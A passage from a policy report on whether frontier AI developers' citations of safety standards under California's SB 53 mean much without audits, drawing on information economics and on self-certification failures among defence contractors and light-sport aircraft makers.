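| 8.3, carrying out and checking the plan | Test records showing 420 safe responses normally and 230 under the most effective attack | Whether the questions and attacks resemble real ones |

The developer passes with 84% and 46%, so its claim of conformity is true, but its model also gave 80 unsafe answers in ordinary use and 270 under attack. The percentages don't show how harmful those answers were. If they repeated textbook facts, they may matter very little. If one of the 270 explained the step at which amateurs usually fail, it could matter more than the other 269 together.

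Clause 8.3 requires the company to verify that its measures work, so a good auditor could object to an obviously weak test or to results that nobody had read. But the auditor would be judging effectiveness against criteria that the company chose, and an expert in management systems may not know which answers would help someone grow a pathogen.

The certificate still rules out some failures, since a developer that had never tested its safeguards, or had no one responsible for them, should fail the audit. It gives outsiders good reason to worry less about chaos inside the company, but almost no evidence about whether a particular safeguard could stop a determined attacker.

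If the developer had cited NIST's framework instead, the relevant outcome would be Measure 2.6. Much the same evidence would support the claim, with the same gaps. The main difference is that no certifier would ask to see that evidence.

### What a performance standard would add

A performance standard for the same safeguard would resemble the pressure test for a water pipe. It would specify the questions, the attackers' skill, the time they get and the highest failure rate allowed, and every developer would face the same test. An outsider could then compare two models or rerun the test after an update.

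Agreeing on such a standard is difficult. If the questions are public, developers can train their models to refuse those questions and few others, and publishing a list of the most dangerous questions in biology is itself hazardous. Attack methods also change quickly, so last year's test may make this year's model look safer than it is. The groundwork is at an early stage. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators increasingly need to disclose, including the exact system they tested, the methods they used to draw out its abilities and the resources they had. It presents these as a foundation for practices that standards bodies could later adopt.

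Meta's 80% and 40% thresholds have the form of a performance standard, although Meta chose them and can change them. They make its framework easier to check on this point than a sentence about ISO/IEC 42001 would be, because another laboratory with access to BioTIER and the model could run the questions and report whether Meta was wrong. Quantitative thresholds are still uncommon, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises the leading companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking them.

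### What five developers cite

The leading American developers say much less about standards than the clause in SB 53 might lead one to expect.

| Developer and document | Standards named | Clauses or editions | How it words the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | ISO 42001 and NIST's framework; ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 for security | None for these standards; one appendix of the EU code | "informed by" for AI risk; "aligned with" for security, plus ISO 27001 certification |
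| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001; NIST 800-171 for security | Revision 3 of NIST 800-171 | "references" for AI risk; "based on" for security |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | None from NIST or ISO; RAND's security levels | Pages of the RAND report | "generally aligned" with RAND's goals |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Apparently none from NIST or ISO | None | No claim about a named standard |
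| Anthropic, announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework | None in the announcement; separate ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | 2023 edition, for the certificate | Certified, for its management system |

The documents are not exactly equivalent. OpenAI states that its framework is the one SB 53 requires, and also said so when publishing it (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind and Meta do not describe theirs that way, so these may not be everything they have prepared to comply with the California law. Anthropic's announcement identifies its Frontier Compliance Framework as its SB 53 document and summarises the contents without mentioning technical standards, but the framework itself may cite some.

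OpenAI and xAI both make their weakest claims about following standards when they discuss catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001 and NIST's framework. That wording gives a court very little to check. xAI (2026) writes that it "references" the same two standards and integrates them into its "benchmarks and safeguards". Neither standard contains a benchmark for dangerous capabilities, and xAI doesn't explain what it took from them.

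Both companies make more definite claims about information security, where the standards are older and more detailed. OpenAI reports certification to ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. xAI names the exact revision of the NIST document it based its controls on. Both also cite SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside accounting firm reports on how a company's controls worked over a period of months. These claims are easier to check, and an outsider has already checked some of them. However, they mainly concern whether someone could steal a model and have little bearing on what a paying customer could get it to do.

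Google DeepMind takes a different approach to security, using levels that the research organisation RAND devised for protecting model weights but aligning itself with RAND's goals rather than the specific measures RAND lists. It is unusually candid about the limits of this reference, quoting RAND's warning that the measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its framework lets the company go below the recommended level if it judges its existing security to be adequate. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest version's tougher security level but criticises the company for continuing to rely on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

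None of the five says that its safeguards against catastrophic misuse conform to a named clause of a published standard. The closest thing to a full claim of conformity is in xAI (2025), an earlier version of the company's framework, which says it "complies with" the law itself, SB 53. This claim is modest because the act mostly asks for descriptions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* calls what the law produces "disclosure of intentions".

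The vague phrase "informed by" may be accurate, because no published standard covers most of what these frameworks deal with, and a company that claimed full conformity would be exaggerating. A lawyer might also choose the phrase to avoid liability for a false statement. An outsider can't tell from the wording which explanation is right, and in either case the phrase is weak evidence that the company has done anything in particular.

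Outsiders can still use standards to ask more specific questions. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) derives 65 criteria from established risk-management standards and applies them to twelve developers' frameworks. This tests what the companies have promised in writing. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a concern about a model passes through thresholds, evaluations, safeguard design, internal review and selective disclosure before the public reads about it. Someone who has only the framework can't see most of those stages.

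### Who writes the standards

Industry plays a large part in writing most of these documents. NIST, a public agency, developed its framework with companies, universities and civil society groups. ISO works through national delegations, whose experts often work for companies with an interest in the result. The Frontier Model Forum consists entirely of AI companies.

JTC 21 is the committee with a published count of its members. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 of the committee's members and found that 55% of them represented companies or consultancies. Seats are only a rough guide to power, since national standards bodies cast the formal votes. But the experts who attend the working groups settle much of the wording before any vote, and a large company can more easily pay someone to attend for years than a small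 charity can.

The usual reply is that industry has the necessary expertise, and to a large extent it does. Few people outside the main developers have trained a frontier model to refuse dangerous requests, or watched thousands of users try to defeat that training. A committee without them might write requirements that are impossible to meet or easy to evade. Legislators seem to have reached a similar view. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the stricter state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice became law.

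Public bodies also have this expertise. OpenAI credits testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute with concrete improvements to its systems, including work on its safeguards against biological misuse. Public bodies can therefore contribute to a demanding technical standard if developers give them access.

Knowing how to reduce a risk also gives nobody special authority to decide how much of it the public should bear. Who sat on the committees may matter less here than their decision to leave that question open. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both let the company choose its acceptable level of risk, so a frontier developer that cites them sets its own limit. A committee with no industry members could have written them the same way, because they have to serve every kind of organisation.

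## The arguments on both sides and what economic theory predicts

People who defend citing standards without an audit tend to argue that audits are premature, costly or dangerous, and that a published promise already constrains a company. They seldom claim that the standards are strict. Their opponents reply that outsiders have little reason to believe a promise they cannot check. Economists have studied a general form of this dispute since 1970, and their models show what each side has to assume for its argument to hold.

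### The case for accepting citations

One argument is that developers know their own systems best. In a letter opposing a California bill on automated decision systems, a coalition including TechNet (2025), a technology trade association, called developers "fully competent" to carry out the required assessments. The bill wasn't about frontier models, but the argument may be stronger for those. But a developer that knows how dangerous its model is may still have reasons to misstate the danger, and its greater expertise makes this harder for outsiders to notice.

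A second argument is flexibility. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment and for relying on existing national and international standards, which helps keep states' rules consistent. Anthropic likewise supported the law partly because it lets developers choose how to implement their safety measures. A company can rewrite its framework in weeks, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that a company can drop a commitment just as quickly, and would rather give a government agency the power to update the rules. Speed is also a better argument for companies' own frameworks than for the standards they cite, which change much more slowly.

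The objection about secrecy is stronger than the one about cost. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testified for the trade association NetChoice that compliance takes money away from AI capabilities and safety research. This is a weak objection for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. TechNet warned that audits could expose sensitive information to competitors or foreign adversaries. Controlled access reduces this risk, and Illinois lets developers keep the most sensitive documents on their own premises. Anthropic is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, so at least one developer thinks it can manage the risk with an outsider it has chosen.

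Industry groups mainly argue that auditors and audit criteria are lacking. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a letter from another trade association to the governor of Illinois, says that AI auditing has no widely recognised certification standards, licensing or oversight. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) adds that there is no agreement on which standards auditors should follow. CCIA wanted Illinois to copy Virginia, which is first studying whether objective measures exist and whether a state agency could oversee the organisations that apply them.

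Bos went further in criticising an Illinois bill that banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. She asked whether a 0.1% chance would be reasonable, or 0.01%, and argued that an auditor with no answer could provide only "theater". This is a good objection to audits of adequacy, but it is less persuasive against audits of whether a company followed its own framework, because an auditor can check whether staff ran the tests they promised to run. And if a requirement is too vague for an auditor to apply, a company's own declaration that it complies can't mean much either.

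The shortage of auditors may also be temporary. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set a 2030 start date for the audits in SB 53, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The audits have since been removed from the bill. Illinois has allowed about 18 months. Bos replies that a deadline doesn't create a method. That is true, but few firms will invest in a method that no customer has to buy.

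A related worry is that early rules could lock in bad practice. Auditors might keep requiring a test long after developers had learned to pass it without making their models safer. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, he warned that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" and asked for rules based on evidence. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by nearly 100 experts, which says that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

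Perhaps the best argument on this side is that publishing a claim makes it enforceable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said companies would define and publish their own safety protocols, "and then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's view that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic also told legislators that without the law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes as models became more powerful. This argument requires only that promises have some force without audits. Its weakness is that the company writes the promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that a developer could lawfully publish a framework saying it does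 essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

Not all developers share the trade associations' position. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology industry's lobbying against the Illinois law.

### The case for requiring a check

Critics of SB 53 start with its vagueness. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* says the law expects companies to describe what they do rather than prove that it works. It argues that such a rule would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but would have made the plant look regulated. Supporters can answer that vague language is honest in a young field, and that it should become more precise. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe the law as a flexible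 structure that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Published frameworks let outsiders see which company gives more detail, but not whether the detail is true.

Selective citation is harder to detect. A developer can name the standards it meets and leave out the others, or run twenty tests and publish only the five best results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models someone who publicly commits to one test but can privately run more and choose which results to show. If the audience is sufficiently uncertain about how many extra tests this person can run, and selective reporting would be tempting, the person always does worse than if they could commit to running only the original test. Suspicion can therefore hurt even an honest developer, which gives it a reason to want an auditor who can confirm that it has hidden nothing.

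SB 53 also doesn't set up inspections, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that the state may therefore enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. Outside testers might be well placed to notice a false claim, but they lack the law's whistleblower protections because legislators removed contractors from the provision. However, a few famous companies with talkative employees get far more attention than an ordinary manufacturer. A developer would struggle to hide that it had cancelled its whole testing programme, but could more easily hide a missing security control that only a few engineers understood.

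The last objection is that citing standards gives the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, used the tobacco industry as its example of companies distorting public understanding. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the report's conclusion that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims". However, a poor audit could mislead people more than a bare citation, because they are likely to trust an auditor's signature more. Neither side seems to have measured how much confidence the public gets from citations or audits.

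### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars. Suppose cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to buyers. Every car should then be sold.

But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. If that price is $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. These cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars won't sell, and the remaining cars are worth about $560 on average to buyers. At any price, the cars for sale are worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold.

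Customers can see for themselves whether a model writes good code, so the market for frontier AI won't disappear this way. But they can't see most of the safety work behind the model. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge sellers by an average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards may therefore raise trust in every company that cites the same standard, including rivals that spent nothing. The theory predicts that developers will do too little safety work even if sales are excellent.

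Customers also have less reason to investigate a chatbot's safety than a car's engine, which makes the problem worse. Someone who buys a bad car suffers for it, but a person who uses a chatbot to write emails is no more likely than anyone else to be harmed if it helps a stranger make a pathogen.

Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, licensing and brand names. Brand names give disappointed customers a way to retaliate, and they fit AI developers well, since these companies are famous and rely on repeat business. But customers can retaliate only after a failure they can see, and a safeguard against a rare disaster could be useless for years before anyone found out.

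### When sellers can prove their claims

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1981, known as the unravelling result. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the field by Dranove and Jin (2010), explains it. In a simple example, four developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and each can prove its score at no cost.

1. If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, 60.
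2. The developer with 90 gains by proving its score, and customers then assume an average of 50 for the other three.
3. The developer with 70 now gains by proving its score, which lowers the assumed average of the last two to 40.
4. The developer with 50 does the same, and customers can work out that the silent one is the worst.

No law requires this disclosure, but the model assumes that sellers can withhold the truth and cannot lie. If developers could announce a score of 90 without proof, all four would do so, and customers would go back to assuming 60. An unaudited claim to follow a standard usually resembles such an announcement, while a test that outsiders can repeat comes much closer to proof.

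Even when proof is available, Dranove and Jin list eight further assumptions behind the basic result. Most of them fit frontier AI developers poorly.

| Assumption | Fit with a few closely watched AI developers |
|---|---|
| Quality has one clear dimension | Poor: a model may be safe against biological misuse and weak against cyberattacks |
| Sellers fully know their own quality, and buyers don't | Partial: developers know more than outsiders but can miss what their models can do |
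| Disclosure costs nothing | Poor: it takes staff time and can reveal secrets or weaknesses |
| Sellers don't react strategically to one another | Poor: a few rivals watch each other closely |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement | Poor: most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people |
| Buyers all want the same thing | Poor: a bank and a hobbyist have different needs |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Partial: specialists may notice a missing test, but most users won't |
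| Everyone knows the range of quality on offer | Poor: nobody knows how safe the best or worst developer is |

Close attention from specialists mainly makes the assumption about silence more plausible. If analysts, journalists and large customers treat an unexplained gap in a framework as bad news, the developer has some reason to fill it, even though most users never read the document.

Mandatory disclosure can also backfire. Dranove and Jin describe models in which companies that must publish their findings respond by investigating less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A developer could therefore avoid unfavorable findings by assessing less thoroughly, and an auditor who checked only the published results wouldn't notice.

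Companies may also avoid disclosure because evidence about one of them could damage the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why even makers of less harmful cigarettes avoided disclosing the long-term harm of smoking. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because several AI developers openly warn that their own technology could be catastrophic.

### When nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and can say anything about it without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk, and it can still convey some information.

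In a simple version of the model, a developer has a true safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The regulator wants its trust in the developer to equal that score, while the developer always wants 10 points more. If the regulator believed exact scores, a developer with a score of 50 would report 60, so the regulator can't believe them. If the developer instead says only "low" or "high", which the regulator takes to mean below or above 30, the regulator gives the average for each range, which is 15 points of trust for "low" and 65 for "high".

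A developer with a score of exactly 30 wants 40 points. Either answer would leave it 25 points away from that, so it has no preference. Developers with lower scores do better by saying "low" and those with higher scores by saying "high", so nobody gains by lying, but the regulator learns only whether a score is above or below 30. If developers wanted 25 or more extra points, their answers would carry no information. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that talk can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

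Whether this applies to AI depends on what developers want. A company that fears causing a disaster may not want a regulator to trust it far more than it deserves. But if a company wants as much trust as possible regardless of the truth, its messages carry no information, as MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024) explain. Developers probably fall between these cases, with safety staff closer to the first and sales staff closer to the second.

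AI companies also have reasons not to lie. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studies speakers who can lie but have stronger reasons not to tell bigger lies. He gives three possible reasons: penalties after a later check, the effort of faking evidence, and people's dislike of lying. All three could affect an AI company, where a serious lie might need many employees to cooperate.

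In the outcomes Kartik analyses, almost everyone exaggerates and listeners discount what they hear, so someone who told the truth would seem worse than they were. Listeners can still identify weaker companies, which make smaller claims than stronger ones. But companies near the top all make the highest claims, so listeners can't fully tell them apart. Claims get closer to the truth as the consequences of lying become more severe. A ban on false statements should therefore make citations more informative, even without routine audits.

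The ban has less effect on vague statements, which carry no penalty in an extension of Kartik's model. The ban may lead a company to write that its approach is "informed by" a standard instead of accurately stating what it does.

### Voluntary clubs

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash developed a theory of voluntary environmental programmes that also applies to safety standards. They treat such a programme as a club whose members spend money on measures the law doesn't require, such as cleaner production, and in return share a good reputation that non-members don't get.

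A club's good reputation attracts companies that want the label without the effort. If the club lets them stay, the public eventually learns that membership means little, and the reputation loses its value. Careful members then benefit less from membership and have a reason to leave or stop trying. To prevent this, Potoski and Prakash point to outside audits, publication of the results and punishment of members that break the rules. A club can use some of these without the others, but an audit puts less pressure on members if its results stay private.

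A company that cites a standard in its SB 53 framework faces even less control than a member of a weak club, because it doesn't have to apply for membership and can't be expelled. The law requires every large developer to address standards, so citing one does little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more like club membership, because a certifier can refuse or withdraw it.

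The small number of frontier developers could make false claims more or less likely to be exposed. Rivals understand each other's work and may recognise a false claim before any official does, and exposing it could win them customers. But exposing it could also bring suspicion or regulation on all of them, so they might prefer to keep quiet. The theory doesn't predict which motive would be stronger.

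### How much a claim should raise confidence

The value of a check depends on how many non-conforming companies claim to conform and how many of those would pass it. Both rates in the following example are assumptions.

Suppose 60 out of 100 companies conform to a standard. All 60 claim to conform, and so do 36 of the other 40. Of these 96 claims, 60 are true, so a claim raises the probability that a company conforms from 60% to only 62.5%. Now suppose an auditor examines all 100 companies, passes the 60 that conform and mistakenly passes 10 of the others. Of the 70 that pass, 60 conform, so a pass raises the probability to about 86%.

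If an auditor passed 90% of the non-conforming companies, confidence would return to 62.5%, no better than with the company's claim alone, so a lax auditor paid by the company may add very little. Retests in other industries provide measured rates that can replace some of these assumptions. There are only five or six frontier developers, so outsiders can also examine each company's history instead of relying on an average.

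### Whether a false claim would pay

How strongly penalties deter false claims depends on the chance of exposure and what exposure would cost. If a developer that lies about following a standard has a 10% chance of paying SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, its expected penalty is $100,000. A company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours.

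Suppose the company saves $5 million on testing and security work by lying. The fine for one violation then couldn't deter it, even if exposure were certain. But exposure could also lead to lost business and lawsuits. The table uses assumed losses of $25 million in business, or 5% of a year's revenue, and $50 million from lawsuits.

| Costs if the lie comes out | Total | Expected cost at a 10% chance of exposure | Expected cost at a 2% chance |
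|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.02 million |
| Fine and lost business | $26 million | $2.6 million | $0.52 million |
| Fine, lost business and lawsuits | $76 million | $7.6 million | $1.52 million |

With all three costs and a 10% chance of exposure, the company expects to lose more than the $5 million it saves by lying. Lying is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 6.6%, as it would be at 2%, so detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. An auditor who caught three-quarters of false claims, as in the previous example, would raise the expected cost to $57 million.

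The larger the company, the smaller the fine is relative to the business it could lose. A developer with an assumed $50 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes, while losing 5% of its revenue would cost it $2.5 billion. It would lose that much only if customers cared enough to leave, and they may not, since a false claim about biological weapons safeguards doesn't make the product any worse for them.

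Lawsuits are just as uncertain. SB 53 gives injured people no right to sue under the act, as Stanford Law School points out, so they would need other legal grounds, such as negligence. Damages from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the company owned, and a company has no financial reason to care about damages beyond what it can pay.

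## Checks of self-declared conformity in other sectors

In several industries, checks of companies' claims about their own conformity have found failure rates from under 2% for energy labels on household products to 100% for a handful of American defence contractors. Much of that spread comes from how the testers chose their targets and what they counted as a failure. Two of the cases resemble the position of AI developers quite closely, because companies declared that they followed a technical standard and the government accepted their declarations without verification.

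### Defence contractors and NIST SP 800-171

The US Department of Defense shares sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data about weapons, with its suppliers. A clause in its contracts requires suppliers that keep this information on their own networks to follow NIST SP 800-171, the security standard that xAI also cites in its framework. The standard covers logins, user access and the reporting of security incidents, among other things. For years the department relied on suppliers to certify their own compliance, and a 2017 memorandum stated that the clause did not require the government to monitor it.

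In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting the information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) started from 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. The auditors picked 26 of them, though not at random, and dropped 17 because the contract had expired, it involved no sensitive information, or the information was stored on government systems. They also re-audited one contractor that had done badly in an earlier audit.

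The auditors tested security controls at the remaining nine contractors and found deficiencies at all of them. Seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Seven allowed weak passwords, six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities, and six did not protect data on removable devices such as USB drives.

Some of these failures were hard to excuse. One small contractor had not secured its servers. It also kept no visitor log because, its office manager said, it didn't get many visitors. Eight months after the inspector general first reported the problem, the contractor from the earlier audit had set only 18 of its more than 200 networked devices to record user activity.

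Other findings depended on how the auditors interpreted the standard. NIST SP 800-171 requires a computer to lock after a period of inactivity but does not specify how long. The auditors criticised contractors that allowed 60 minutes, comparing them with a 15-minute limit that applied to the department's own systems but not to contractors. The standard also does not specify how many failed logins to allow, but in that case the auditors accepted that five contractors had met its intent by assessing the risk and choosing their own limit. Conformity is harder to judge when a standard leaves such choices to the company, even for an auditor on site.

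All nine audited contractors had deficiencies, but the auditors did not choose them at random, so the result can't be used to estimate how many of the other 12,000 have deficiencies. The same result from a random sample would have implied, with 95% confidence, that at least 72% of similar contractors had some deficiency. The audit also looked for 11 kinds of weakness. A contractor with a 90% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, would still have a 69% chance of failing at least one. The finding that all nine had deficiencies is therefore less damning than it seems, and the finding that seven lacked proper login protection is more informative.

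The audit measured missing controls rather than false statements. A contractor could list an unfinished control in a plan with dates for completing it, so a missing control did not always make the contractor's declaration untrue. But officials had treated the paperwork as proof. A lawyer for one naval command believed that a contractor's self-certification was sufficient oversight. An official at the Missile Defense Agency thought two contractors were fully compliant because each had a written security plan for fixing its weaknesses. The DoD Office of Inspector General replied that such a plan gives no basis for deciding whether the controls exist and work. A published AI framework likewise gives no basis for deciding whether the controls it describes exist and work.

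#### Scores and outside assessments

The inspector general recommended that the department check contractors' compliance at least once a year. A new rule required contracting officers, from November 2020, to verify that contractors had implemented the standard, but the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* points out that it covered only new contracts and some extended ones. Under this rule, contractors score their own security on a scale from −203 to 110 and report the score to the department. Government assessors can examine some contractors more closely. Under the department's scoring method, a self-assessed score has a confidence level of "low".

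One False Claims Act case shows that a company's reported score can be wrong by 246 points on a 313-point scale without its customer noticing. According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle. Because a whistleblower brought the case, it is not evidence of how common such errors are. The settlement was several times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, even though MORSECORP is far smaller than any frontier AI developer.

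The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) compiled weaknesses that recurred in its audits and in fraud investigations of contractors. These sources lean towards contractors that someone already suspected, so they are better for identifying which controls fail than for measuring how many contractors fail them.

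The department's larger response was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), set up in 2019. The programme sorts contractors into levels by the sensitivity of the information they hold, and those at the lower levels can assess themselves. Phase I, which began in November 2025, relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase II would have required many contractors holding sensitive information to be assessed by an accredited outside firm from 10 November 2026.

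Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reports that on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II of its cybersecurity certification programme before it started and ordered a 60-day review. The department kept self-assessments but dropped the planned requirement for outside certification. Officials feared that the requirement would drive businesses out of defence work. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), the estimated cost to small businesses was more than $7 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, gives a shortage of assessors as another reason for the suspension.

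*DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) reports that the suspension was still in place at the end of August and the task force was still working. Contractors must still follow NIST SP 800-171, and the department can still require them to assess themselves (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). Self-assessment therefore remains the usual check, seven years after an audit found that self-certification had failed to reveal serious gaps.

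Officials said the suspension was meant to keep companies in the defence industry and cut red tape, and that they were not lowering the security requirements. It doesn't mean that contractors' declarations have become more reliable. Of the officials' practical reasons, the shortage of assessors is the more relevant to frontier AI, since AI companies could easily pay for audits.

### Light-sport aircraft and ASTM standards

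In 2004 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, created a category for small recreational aircraft and let manufacturers declare that their aircraft met private standards. The standards come from ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for many industries. The FAA's *Consensus Standards, Light-Sport Aircraft* (2005) explains that the agency joined the ASTM committee that wrote them instead of developing its own through rulemaking. The FAA then reviewed the finished standards before accepting them. An aircraft maker's citation therefore has one advantage over a citation in an SB 53 framework, because a public agency has already judged the standard good enough.

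The manufacturer signs a statement of compliance for each aircraft. In it, the company declares that the aircraft meets a named standard, that it has tested the aircraft on the ground and in flight, and that it will monitor and correct safety problems. It also agrees to give the FAA unrestricted access to its facilities. Before the aircraft gets its airworthiness certificate, an inspector checks whether it is in a condition to fly safely, but relies on the manufacturer's statement to decide whether the aircraft meets the standard.

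To see how well self-certification of light-sport aircraft was working, FAA staff visited 14 manufacturers and 16 distributors between September 2008 and March 2009. AVweb's *FAA Finds Self-Certification Process Effective For LSA*, written while the visits were under way, describes the sample as random and the visits as lasting eight hours on average. The agency wanted a general picture of the industry rather than a compliance audit of any one company.

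The FAA's *Light-Sport Aircraft Manufacturer Assessment* (2010) found that "the majority" of the 30 facilities visited "could not fully demonstrate their ability to comply with certain consensus standards". Manufacturers were signing statements of compliance for aircraft that might not fully meet the standards, and the assessors concluded that the FAA should reconsider relying on those statements alone. The FAA reported 93% confidence that the 30 facilities represented the whole industry, but that figure means little without a margin of error. "The majority" is also a vague way to report a result from 30 visits.

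Some aircraft manufacturers lacked ordinary quality controls, and many had no system for correcting recurring faults. Distributors often assembled and inspected aircraft without using the manufacturer's procedures or records. The assessors warned that poor documentation could make it very difficult to establish later whether an aircraft conformed. An outside audit may then be inconclusive because the company has not kept the evidence the auditor needs.

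A few of the declarations seem to have been untrue. The FAA's *Issuance of Special Airworthiness Certificates for Light-Sport Category Aircraft* (2012) describes American firms that assembled aircraft shipped in pieces from abroad and declared themselves the manufacturers. These firms did not or could not carry out the functions they had attested to, including monitoring the aircraft for safety problems after sale.

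The FAA found, though, that most companies couldn't prove their claims, not that the claims were false. Midway through the visits, *FAA gives light sport industry a progress report*, from the pilots' association AOPA, said that the main problems concerned paperwork and that nobody had reported any safety problems. According to FlightGlobal, Randy Babbitt, then the FAA's administrator, said that accident rates for factory-built light-sport aircraft were much like those in the rest of general aviation. AVweb's *FAA Review Raises Issues With LSA System* reported that when the final report came out, the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, were still generally satisfied with the industry's safety record.

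#### How the FAA responded

The FAA continued to use manufacturers' declarations but added checks. In 2012 it announced that it would be more involved in certification. If it found a manufacturer's statement inaccurate, it would withhold the certificate until the company showed that the aircraft met the standard. The FAA's *Special Light-Sport Aircraft Audit Program* (2013) then assigned FAA inspectors to audit manufacturers and look for trends across the industry.

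In July 2025, however, the agency widened the category, which originally covered small two-seat aircraft. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025) lets manufacturers also declare conformity for helicopters, faster aircraft and aircraft with retractable landing gear, with no limit on weight. Aeroplanes in the category can now have four seats, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 22.100*.

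The new manufacturing rules took effect on 24 July 2026. The FAA's *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions* sets out who has to check what:

- Trained staff must decide whether each aircraft meets the standards, and the person who signs the statement must have training and certification for that task.
- The manufacturer must have a documented quality system and audit itself.
- It must tell the FAA at least six months before it delivers the first aircraft of a new model, so that the agency can schedule an audit.
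- The FAA may carry out that audit if it has the resources.
- The FAA encourages audits by independent third parties but does not require them.

The training requirement comes from the 2010 assessment, as the FAA acknowledged in its proposed rule, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023). It is based on the view that the failures resulted mainly from people not understanding the standards. That was a real problem, and the assessors had found the companies cooperative and keen to build safe aircraft. Training does less to stop a company that understands the standard and declares compliance without meeting it. The 2023 proposal still describes the manufacturer's statement as the "primary evidence" of compliance.

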